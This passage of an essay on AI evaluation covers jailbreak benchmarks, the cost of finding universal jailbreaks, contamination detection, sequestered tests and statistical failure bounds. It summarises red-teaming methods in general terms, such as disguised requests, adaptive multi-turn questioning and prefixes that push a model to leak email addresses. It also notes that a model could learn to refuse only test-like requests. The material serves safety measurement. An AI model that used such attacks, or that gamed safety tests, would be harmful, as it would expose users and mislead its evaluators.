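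The first full version of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark came out in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) specifies an adversary who sends one text prompt, sees the answer, and has no access to the model's weights or hidden instructions. The test excludes multi-turn conversations, images and agents with tools.

The team chose 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and sent them to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The main measure is the "resilience gap", the drop in the share of acceptable answers under attack. On average, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. For violent crime they rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, so a model that consistently refuses plain requests may still answer disguised ones unsafely.

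Three of the large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or answered in a form that confused the judge. The team can't yet tell which, so a small gap between results with and without the attack doesn't prove that a model has good safeguards.

The judge is the benchmark's weakest part. In a check against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of acceptable ones. By the formula above, a judge with that false-alarm rate would flag about 38% of a perfectly safe model's answers as unsafe. The average unsafe rate reported under attack was less than half of that, so the judge must have raised far fewer false alarms in the benchmark than in the check, perhaps because the benchmark included more plain refusals. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates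 to correct the scores. The team grades each model relative to a reference model, which removes errors common to both but not errors that depend on a model's style.

MLCommons keeps the attack prompts and the judge's configuration secret so that developers can't train against them and criminals can't copy them. Authorised auditors can see the details. This is a reasonable compromise, although it means a developer can't run the same test on its own.

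The benchmark's contributors include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, which shows that people from rival companies can agree on a threat model. Their participation doesn't commit their employers to using the benchmark before releasing a model. The team left closed models for later versions, partly because the models' terms of service may forbid adversarial testing and partly to keep the benchmark's prompts out of other companies' hands. The benchmark therefore doesn't yet cover the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

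### A comparison priced in dollars

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has compared closed models without waiting for their developers to agree on a test. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), developers had described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyberattacks.

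Finding an attack that worked in every field tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one that worked on Grok 4.5 for cyberattack requests alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

Fixing the success rate in advance and reporting the price of reaching it neatly solves the budget problem. But the price depends on the attacker's tools. These figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

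### Whether red teaming forces a common specification

A developer that red teams its own model mainly wants to find failures and fix them. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent has failed, whatever threat model other companies use. To check whether a fix worked, the developer only has to repeat its own test with the same judge and budget.

A fixed specification could even hinder red teaming. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, describe red teaming as a critical thinking exercise that should question a system's basic assumptions, including whether anyone should build it. Companies practise AI red teaming even though, the paper reports, the field has no consensus on its scope, structure or assessment.

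In the payoff model from earlier sections, a company gains v − p − c by switching alone to a shared test. If automated red teaming raises the value of the company's private test and the shared test by the same amount, the gain from switching doesn't change. Automated red teaming would push companies toward a shared specification only if it worked much better with one.

A common threat model works better for comparing models, since two success rates mean little unless they share the same criterion, requests, budget and combining rule. But buyers and regulators want that comparison more than most developers do, and developers have so far put up with results that nobody can compare. Ulurmak and Kurban looked at public evidence on ten frontier models and found no single broad safety protocol that developers applied consistently to them.

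Developers have more to gain from sharing attacks. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and a common format would let each company quickly test the other's discoveries. The format would have to include the exact prompt, the target's settings and the definition of success. Maple, Yucel and colleagues couldn't always reproduce published success rates for attacks, partly because some researchers had counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, while others had counted only answers that actually helped with the request. Companies could share attacks and still keep their own budgets and pass marks, but they may hesitate to give a rival a working attack on their own product.

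To verify a claim such as "fewer than 1% of these requests succeed within 100 attempts", an outside auditor needs the logs and a complete written specification of the test. The auditor can verify the claim even if no other developer uses the same test.

The strongest push toward a common threat model would come from a customer that required one. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard, a list of attacks that every frontier model should withstand, and suggests that governments make meeting it a condition of purchase. A government that did so would have to specify the attack tools and the judge in its purchasing terms.

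## Detecting contamination and keeping tests secret

Contamination usually starts by accident. People publish a benchmark, others copy and discuss it, and a developer's software later collects those pages for training data along with the rest of the web. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was exposed from the start because its tasks come from public software projects, whose bug fixes and release notes were already online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the official fix or the exact task description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identifier.

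Deleting exact copies of a test from the training data doesn't remove all contamination. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what can remain: paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions, and synthetic data or answers from another model that had been exposed to the test.

Contamination can raise a model's score without making the model more capable. One SWE-bench task could be passed only by using a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description never required. GPT-5.2 worked out the name by recalling the software's release notes. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If it solved all of them through recall, contamination added about six points to its score, as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

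Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured the effect in a controlled experiment. They split MuSR, a benchmark of 250 reasoning problems, into halves and wrote four new versions of each problem in one half. They trained three small models on 10,000 examples, with and without these 500 rewritten problems among them.

| Model | Gain on problems with rewritten versions in training | Gain on the other half |
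|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The last column is the worrying one because this training included no version of those problems. The models had apparently learned how MuSR problems work. Olmo's score on a related detective-story benchmark didn't improve, but it was close to chance anyway.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other tests. The researchers chose four versions per 10,000 examples because they had estimated that rate for MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises that resemble a lot of ordinary code, but they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's later-stage training data. Part of Olmo's 11.4-point gap also came from the clean model getting worse during training.

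### Searching the training data

A developer that has a test's text can search its training data for passages that also appear in the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

This works well on plain copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in data used to train Olmo 3. Olmo's developers have since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the copies only because Olmo's training data is public, whereas the leading commercial developers keep theirs private.

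The search misses most reworded test items. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied published filters to training examples that matched a test item in substance, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the matches for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 0.6% for MBPP. However, some of these examples are legitimate training material. One is ordinary code for flattening a nested list, which happens to solve an MBPP exercise, and a filter strict enough to remove it would also remove much useful code.

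*Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) tested contamination detectors on synthetic training data and scored them by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of contaminated examples caught (1 is perfect). Overlap search scored 0.925 on verbatim copies and 0.40 on paraphrases. When the synthetic data copied only a benchmark's pattern of reasoning, existing methods scored between 0.21 and 0.31, and the paper's own method scored 0.65.

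Overlap search can also raise false alarms. A reading test built from Wikipedia passages will match any training set that includes Wikipedia, even if the questions and answers are absent.

Test designers can make the search easier by putting a long random code, often called a canary, in every file. Before training, developers delete any document that contains the code. An outsider can also give a model the start of the code and ask for the rest. A code of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that completes it has almost certainly seen it. The model may still not have seen the questions, since someone may have quoted the code alone. The method also misses any copy of the test if someone has removed the code. It could not have protected SWE-bench's fixes, which were online before anyone could mark them.

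### Testing the model for traces of the items

Without the training data, an auditor has to look for signs of contamination in the model itself. The simplest detectors compute a score from a test item and the probability the model gave each of its words. High probabilities suggest that the model has seen the text, but the text may also just be easy to predict.

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 11 open models with known training data. It set each detector to raise false alarms on about 5% of the datasets a model hadn't seen.

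| Detector | What it looks at | Share of seen datasets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average probability of the text | 12% |
| Min-K% | The least probable words only | 13% |
| zlib | Probability, adjusted for how repetitive the text is | 15% |
| CoDeC | Change in probabilities after the model reads similar items | 70% |
| The researchers' own method | Change in the model's guesses after it reads similar items | 89% |

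The last two detectors work because similar items help a model predict unfamiliar text but tend to disrupt its recall of memorised text. The newest one needs only the model's predicted next word, not probabilities.

A flag from a weak detector is poor evidence of contamination when contamination is rare. If one dataset in ten were contaminated, about 21% of the datasets flagged by the loss detector would actually be contaminated, compared with about 66% for the newest method.

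The newest method did much worse on leading commercial models. It requires a model to continue a text, but in 93% of tests without added context, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 replied as an assistant instead. Results for two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.6 didn't clearly separate older benchmarks from new control texts. Extra context seldom changes strong models' predictions because they already predict ordinary text so well, and this detector may therefore become less useful as models improve.

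In a completion test, the auditor gives the model the start of a question and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) cites an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, word for word from the first 60% of the text. Anand measured how often the test is wrong, using 60 recent problems from the AIME mathematics contest. Seven models completed none of these word for word when given 40% or 60% of the text. When given 80%, they completed 8.6% word for word, largely because many AIME problems end in a stock request such as "Find m+n".

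Anand also found signs that the test misses contamination. Two DeepSeek models built on Qwen2.5-Math showed almost no distinctive recall of MATH-500. They may still have benefited from what the original model learned, though Anand didn't establish this.

Later training could also hide contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that more reinforcement learning hides the evidence better. But three of the detectors it tested averaged only 51% to 56% before that training, on a scale where 50% is guessing, so there was little evidence left to hide. A detector that compares the model with a reference model still averaged 88% after 64 steps of reinforcement learning.

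### The order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, offer a test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. A model that trained on a benchmark file may have memorised the order of the questions as well as their content. The auditor joins the questions together in the published order and records how probable the model finds the whole text. The auditor then does the same for m random orders and counts the number, k, that the model finds more probable than the published one. The p-value is

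p = (k + 1)/(m + 1)

Suppose the model assigns the published order a higher probability than each of 999 random orders. Then k = 0 and m = 999, so p = 1/1000. If the model had not been trained on the file, the published order would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. If 12 random orders had been more probable than the published one, p would be 13/1000.

This works only if the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely when the designers made the file. They aren't exchangeable if the designers numbered them, sorted them by difficulty or grouped them by topic, because a model might then assign the published order a higher probability without having seen it. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the 57 subject files in MMLU because the test flagged those files even for models that couldn't have trained on them. They ask designers to shuffle their questions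 and say publicly that they did.

With m random orders, the p-value can't fall below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence requires a huge number of them. A faster version splits the file into sections and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to random orders in each. In an experiment with a small model, it easily detected benchmarks that appeared at least ten times in the training data. The fewest copies it could detect was about four, and it could not reliably detect a single copy.

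Even a low p-value needs careful interpretation when an auditor runs many tests. In 38 tests of public models, the lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. A p-value that low would appear by chance in about 4% of batches of 38 tests.

The order test also needs word probabilities, which commercial providers increasingly restrict. It finds only verbatim copies in the original order, so a developer could defeat it by shuffling the questions before training.

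### Comparing scores on new and old items

Auditors can also look for the effect of contamination by rewriting the test items at the same difficulty and comparing the model's scores on the two versions. This needs only ordinary access to the model. If a model scores 80% on 500 original items and 74% on 500 rewritten ones, the six-point gap is slightly larger than the usual margin of error of about five points. With 100 items in each version, the margin would be over 11 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

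Rewritten items might also be accidentally harder, and the resulting drop in scores would look like contamination. More seriously, a comparison with rewritten problems could miss most of the inflation, because in the MuSR experiment contamination also raised scores on problems the model hadn't seen. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend adding a different benchmark from the same field, on which the model already scores well above chance. If a model improves greatly on the main benchmark but not on the other, it has probably learned the test more than the skill.

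An auditor can check for contamination without rewriting the test by comparing scores on items released before and after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. A lower score on the newer items suggests contamination, but those items may just be harder. They may also not be new. Researchers found close versions of several AIME 2025 problems that were online before the contest. On small tests, a drop is also hard to distinguish from chance. If a model solves 27 of 30 older contest problems and 24 of 30 newer ones, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points.

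### What a shared specification has to record

These methods work only if the specification of the test includes certain details, most of which cost little to record.

| Method | Access the auditor needs | Details the specification needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap search | Training data | Exact wording, item identifiers and hashes |
| Marker strings | The developer's filters, or the model | The marker, in every copy of the file |
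| Probability and completion tests | Word probabilities, or a model that continues raw text | Exact wording, and newer items in the same style as controls |
| Order test | Word probabilities | The published order, a hash of the file and a statement that the designers shuffled it |
| Rewritten items | Ordinary use of the model | The identifier of each item's original, and identical scoring |
| Comparison by date | Ordinary use of the model | Release date of each item, and the model's training cutoff |

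A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text, and changing even one character produces a different code. Two auditors can compare hashes to check that they used the same file without sending it to each other. This check is useful because files can change unnoticed. Batzner and colleagues found HELM rows that had been reordered, for example, and a change of order would invalidate an order test.

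Without release dates and training cutoffs, a comparison can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose designers publish a benchmark in March. Model A, whose training data ends in January, scores 60%, and Model B, whose training data ends in June, scores 66%. If contamination added 10 points to B's score, B would have scored 56% without it, and a buyer who trusted the published scores would choose the weaker model. A tester who knew the dates could compare both models on items released after June. The cutoff should also cover any other model whose answers went into the training data, since that model may have seen the test.

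Developers' contamination reports are just as hard to compare. Suppose one developer reports no contamination after a search for 13-word overlaps, and another reports that a completion test with 80% prefixes flagged 9% of items. The first developer's search would miss paraphrases, and Anand's false-alarm rate could account for every item the second developer flagged, so the reports don't show which developer has more contamination. Ulurmak and Kurban want audits to record the detector's access, its false positives, the data used to calibrate it, and the time between the benchmark's release and the training cutoff. They also advise treating "no contamination detected" as a statement about the method used, not proof that the training data is clean.

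### NIST's sequestered tests

A sequestered test avoids most of these problems. The test's owner withholds the items from developers, and an outside party runs the test.

NIST launched such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Participation is voluntary. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, organisations can join as data providers, who submit an original dataset that others can't access and a task to perform on it, or as model providers, who submit models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data and publishes each model's scores with the name of the organisation that submitted it. According to NIST's *FAQs*, both data and models are protected as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified.

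| Test | What the model receives | What it must decide | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | An image of electrical measurements from a tiny semiconductor device | The probability that the device shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 |
| Human genome variant curation | An image of part of a genome and a list of variants | Whether all the variants were identified correctly | 10,000 |
| Public safety events | Three frames from a video | Whether they show a public safety event | 3,000 |

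The specification for the quantum dot test, which NIST (2026) published in May, shows how much a tester can reveal without giving away the questions. It defines the task, describes how experts checked the correct answers and gives the scoring formula, which is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. It mentions a fixed prompt but doesn't give the wording.

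NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists an unnamed example model with an error of 0.27 on this test, and a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.30. Because the formula is public, anyone can work out that the example model did worse than a program that ignored the images and always gave each of the three answers a probability of one third, which would have an error of at most 0.22. On the genome test, the example model's average error rate was 56%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. But outsiders can't tell whether the model, the prompt or the hidden data caused these poor results.

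AITE launched with three tests and results for that one model, and NIST will accept very few others in the first phase. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks. None of the first three tests measures a dangerous ability, so a good result would be almost no evidence of whether a model is safe to release.

### What outsiders lose

Keeping a test secret can hide its mistakes, and public benchmarks have contained many. OpenAI's staff and outside engineers examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the scoring programs rejected correct solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. Later that year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken and withdrew the recommendation.

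People outside OpenAI could also find these errors. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described auditing SWE-Bench Pro independently, judging 15–24% of its tasks unsolvable, and getting no reply after reporting the problem to the maintainers. OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks. The full benchmark has 1,865 tasks, according to the software company Tessl, and outsiders can't check the held-out ones in the same way.

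A test's owner can reduce this drawback by publishing a few sample items, letting independent auditors inspect the rest in confidence, and releasing old items once it has replaced them. It can also publish a hash of the hidden file before testing starts, so auditors can later confirm nobody changed the questions. The file should include a long random code, because someone could otherwise guess a short question and check the guess against the hash.

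Hidden items can still leak during the test. If a tester sends questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer could record them. Running the model in the tester's environment prevents this, but the developer then has to trust the tester with its model. The EU's solution is to let the Commission order a company not to log the Commission's tests.

### Training to the test

A common public test gives every developer the same target. A developer can train on similar questions without copying any from the test, and the MuSR experiment suggests that this can be enough to raise a score. The more buyers and regulators rely on one benchmark, the more a developer gains from training this way.

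Rotating the test questions makes memorising them less useful. If a tester draws 500 questions at random from a pool of 10,000 for each round, only about 25 from one round will reappear in the next. But developers can still learn the style of the pool, so the tester also needs to change the kinds of task from time to time.

Rotating test questions makes scores harder to compare over time. A tester can run an older reference model on both the old and new questions and adjust for any difference in difficulty. The reference model's training data should end before either set appeared. Otherwise, the old questions might seem easier only because the model was trained on them.

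Withholding the questions gives better protection, but a developer can still learn from its scores. Suppose it submits 20 equally good versions of a model to a test with a standard error of two points. The best of the 20 will score, on average, almost four points too high by luck alone. The tester should therefore limit submissions or use new questions for the final score.

Some training to the test is harmless. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo on rewritten MBPP exercises, its score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. A developer that makes a model better at programming by training it for a programming test has done what the test was meant to encourage. Training for a safety test is riskier, because a model could learn to refuse the kinds of harmful request on the test and still help with other harmful ones.

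### How strongly contamination pushes developers together

*To Be or to Game* predicts that contamination checks will also push developers toward a shared specification language. The checks do work better with common metadata, but a benchmark's designers can supply most of it without any change by developers, and developers have little reason to supply the rest. A developer that publishes its training cutoff and runs a good detector may have to lower its own score, while buyers get most of the benefit.

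Developers already check for contamination in their own ways. According to a summary called *Benchmark Contamination*, Anthropic used a Claude model to compare SWE-bench answers with the official fixes and estimate the probability of memorisation. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI and Google did in the documents it reviewed. Requiring developers to report the same details would reduce these differences, and the shared reporting formats could include those details.

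Contamination may even push developers away from shared tests. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because they no longer helped it judge its models, and said it would invest in privately written tests. This makes sense for one company, but if each developer writes its own tests, outsiders can no longer compare models as they could with the public benchmark.

When an outside organisation runs a sequestered test, developers' results can be compared without the developers first agreeing on a specification, because that organisation chooses the items, prompt and scoring for everyone. NIST therefore has considerable control over any test it runs, but it can't make a developer take part. A buyer could push developers to take part by requiring an AITE result, once the programme has a test that measures something the buyer needs to know.

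## Statistical bounds on failure over a stated set of inputs

A score on a sequestered test measures the model's performance on the hidden items. If the tester drew those items at random from a larger population of inputs, the score can be used to calculate an upper bound on how often the model would fail across that population, including on untested inputs. This is the simplest formal guarantee for an AI model. It is weaker than the soundness bound that *To Be or to Game* sets as a goal, because it applies to randomly drawn inputs, not to the worst input an adversary could find.

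### From a sample to a bound

The tester first fixes a distribution of inputs, meaning the set of possible inputs and the probability of each. The tester then draws N inputs independently, runs the model on each and counts the failures, k. The observed failure rate, k/N, will rarely equal the true rate, so the tester also reports an upper limit on the true rate.

The usual method dates from 1934 and takes its name from the statisticians Clopper and Pearson. It finds the highest true failure rate at which a result this good would still be plausible. For a one-sided 95% bound, that is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would happen 5% of the time:

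Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of N. Software solves this with the beta distribution. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the method to bound how many attacks a safety filter misses. It writes the answer as Beta⁻¹(1 − β; k + 1, N − k), where β is the accepted chance of error. One failure in 300 trials gives an observed rate of 0.33% but a 95% upper bound of 1.57%.

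The 95% refers to the method. If many testers used it, at least 95% of their bounds would be correct, but nobody could tell which ones were wrong.

If there are no failures, the sum has a single term, (1 − p)ᴺ, and the bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
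| 3 million | 1 in a million |

### Harms that must be very rare

Public safety benchmarks have too few prompts for the bottom half of this table. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73.1% of the time. The same model would pass the largest prompt set in that review, which has 2,100 prompts, about 12% of the time.

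Even a bound of 1 in 10,000 can be too loose. If a chatbot received 10 million requests a day of the kind tested, the bound would allow 1,000 failures a day, which might be tolerable for rude answers but not for usable weapons instructions. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

Some failures also appear only rarely when a model answers the same request many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found requests that drew a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more tries, and proposes a way to estimate such probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another approach, which uses extreme value theory, the statistics of events such as record floods, to forecast from a small test how risk will grow with use. These methods are probably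 the only practical way to study very rare harms. But a forecast requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, whereas the Clopper-Pearson bound needs only independent draws from one distribution.

### Why the bound needs a specification

A result of no failures in 3,000 trials can put a bound on the failure rate only if the tester has fixed the input distribution, the sampling rule and the judge that identifies failures. A developer can publish an ordinary score while leaving these vague.

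The sampling rule is the easiest to overlook. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeated the same prompts many times on a small Gemma model and found a failure rate of about 5.5% even with randomness set to zero. Repeating a prompt can reveal such failures, but it can't replace testing many different prompts. A tester who sends 30 random prompts 100 times each gets 3,000 answers but has sampled only 30 prompts from the population. Even if every answer is safe, up to about 10% of prompts in that population could still reliably cause a failure.

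Developers' published failure rates of zero often can't be used in the formula, which requires the number of independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results from several developers, and none of their counts met this requirement. OpenAI counted repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task's complexity. A "0%" reported without counts is even less usable, because it could be rounded. Four failures in 1,000 trials round to 0%, but they raise the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.9%, from 0.3% with no failures. The audit looked at one early document per developer, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

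The specification also has to say how many versions of the model the developer tested, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if the developer reports only the best of 20. A simple correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the bound for a result with no failures from about 3/N to about 6/N.

### How a Lumos program works

Lumos is a programming language for writing specifications that include all of these choices. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, demonstrate it with a test from Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, which bounds how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer during a conversation of several turns. This is a simplified version of the program:

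```
estimateProb 0.05 1000 "Clopper-Pearson":
   q1 := sample(all questions)
   q2 := sample(neighbours of q1)
   q3 := sample(neighbours of q2, except q1)
   r1, r2, r3 := the model's answers in one conversation
   toEstimate(safe(r1) and safe(r2) and safe(r3))
```

The questions form a graph in which a line joins any two questions with similar meanings. One small example has seven questions related to buying illegal drugs, such as how to find dealers and pay untraceably. The program picks the first question at random, then follows the lines to two more, which keeps the conversation on topic. If all choices are equally likely and the first two questions each have two possible next questions, the sequence has a probability of 1/7 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 28. This graph has only 22 possible sequences, few enough to try them all, but the real tests use graphs of 100 questions.

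The program sends the model each question with the conversation so far. An outside judge marks the three answers, and the conversation passes only if all three are safe. The program's first line makes Lumos repeat this process 1,000 times and calculate a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, which is the certificate.

The formula requires the trials to be independent and identically distributed, so Lumos starts each one from the same state. The judge must also keep no memory between trials and never change. If its provider quietly updated it halfway through, the certificate would be invalid.

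A tester can make the questioner adaptive by changing a few lines, so that the next question moves closer to the harmful goal if the model answers and farther from it if the model refuses. The certificate then covers only that strategy, and an attacker could use others.

Lumos can also express earlier specifications of this kind. One tests for bias by comparing answers to prompts that differ only in whether an engineer is male or female. Another draws medical questions from a database of drugs and diseases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote correct Lumos programs for all six kinds of specification in the paper, after the researchers revised their plain-English descriptions up to three times. The programs were about half as long as equivalent Python programs. The effort of writing a formal specification is therefore no longer a strong reason to avoid one.

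### What the certificates found

Wang and colleagues tested six models on 68 harmful goals from HarmBench. They used 50 conversations for each combination of goal and distribution, with GPT-4o as the judge. For three of the models, the table gives the median 95% intervals for the share of cybercrime conversations with a harmful answer.

| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreaks | Related questions | Related questions ending near the goal | Adaptive questions |
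|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |

The 7% upper bound on Nova Premier's failure rate is the lowest that 50 conversations allow. With no failures, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/50), or about 7%. The test can therefore separate bad models from good ones, but it can't show that any model is very safe.

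The first distribution, random questions, was the easiest of the four for Claude Sonnet 4 and the hardest for DeepSeek-R1. If each developer chose its own distribution, Anthropic would have reason to choose random questions and DeepSeek would have reason to choose related ones, and both certificates would be valid.

Some of the researchers work at Amazon, which makes Nova. In its technical report on the later Nova 2 models, Amazon lists this certification method among its evaluations and calls the models' performance strong, but gives no bounds alongside that claim.

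Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two small models that answer questions about images. The images were simulated scenes from a car's point of view, and the researchers report using 200 samples for each specification. In one specification, the model had to say whether a right turn was possible, and the correct answer was always yes. Qwen2-VL was right 83.2% of the time in clear weather but only 6% of the time in heavy rain, with an interval of 3% to 10%. The researchers describe the heavy-rain result as at least a 90% chance of incorrect and unsafe responses.

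"Incorrect" is fair, but "unsafe" is doubtful, because a failure here means refusing to make a possible turn, and in the published example the model advised against turning because of poor visibility. The other model, LLaVA, had a more alarming result. It correctly judged whether the car needed to stop only 19% to 30% of the time in clear weather, and in one case it called the road clear with a barrier straight ahead. The sample size also needs checking, since 83.2% of 200 isn't a whole number, though 208 out of 250 would fit.

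The other main result is that Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses. The researchers took ten prompts based on the Enron emails, a public archive of messages from a collapsed company, and added 50 random prefixes to each prompt to override the model's caution. A program called BEAVER calculated limits on the probability of a leak over all the answers the model could give. Each sample was therefore a range of probabilities rather than a pass or fail, and Lumos combined the samples with a different formula, the empirical Bernstein bound.

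The 24% is an average over very different prompts. For three of them the certified chance of a leak was at least 79%, and for the other seven the test didn't certify any chance of a leak. The average was the same without the attack's prefixes. When the researchers sampled one ordinary answer per prompt, the interval for leaks was 1% to 6%. They attribute the gap to the model's default settings, which don't cover every answer it could give. That explanation is hard to reconcile with three prompts on which most of the possible answers were leaks, so a buyer shouldn't read 24% as the rate users would see.

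### A benchmark's items and the population behind them

Most benchmarks don't start from a defined distribution. Their designers write or collect questions, and readers treat the score as a measure of something broader. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the similar questions that the test represents.

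Suppose a model answers 200 questions ten times each and gets half of its 2,000 answers right. If it always gets the same 100 questions right, its benchmark accuracy, meaning its accuracy on these 200 questions, is 50% with almost no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the wider set of questions these were drawn from, has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, because another 200 questions might include more or fewer that it can answer. If the model instead has an even chance of answering each question correctly, the margin is about 2 points for both.

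The NIST team tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST's summary, *New Report*, shows that the intervals on GPQA-Diamond were wider for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions. A buyer who chose between two such models by their scores might pay for a difference that exists only on the benchmark's questions.

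The team also tried a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. It gave similar accuracy estimates with narrower intervals but required more assumptions. It also showed that the difficulty labels from GPQA-Diamond's question writers were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models.

A regulator usually needs generalized accuracy, because users will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark. But no statistical method can turn a hand-picked set of questions into a random sample. Lumos avoids this by defining the population first and drawing the questions from it.

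### Where the bound stops applying

Real users' requests follow a different distribution from the tester's. If no request is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test, the true failure rate can be at most ten times the bound. The bound doesn't limit failures on requests that the test would never produce.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how badly an error limit can transfer to new questions. It used a set of science questions to choose confidence thresholds that should keep each model's error rate under 20% on the questions it answered. It then applied the same thresholds to TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Although this was only a change of subject, with nobody trying to cause errors, all five models exceeded the limit, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points.

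The judge's mistakes also affect the bound, because the formula counts the answers the judge flags. If the judge catches only half of the real failures, the true bound is twice the reported one. False alarms do less damage, since people can recheck 30 flagged answers, but nobody will reread the 29,970 that passed. The same arithmetic applies to testing the judge. If it catches all of 30 known failures, the test shows only that it misses no more than about 10% of failures like those.

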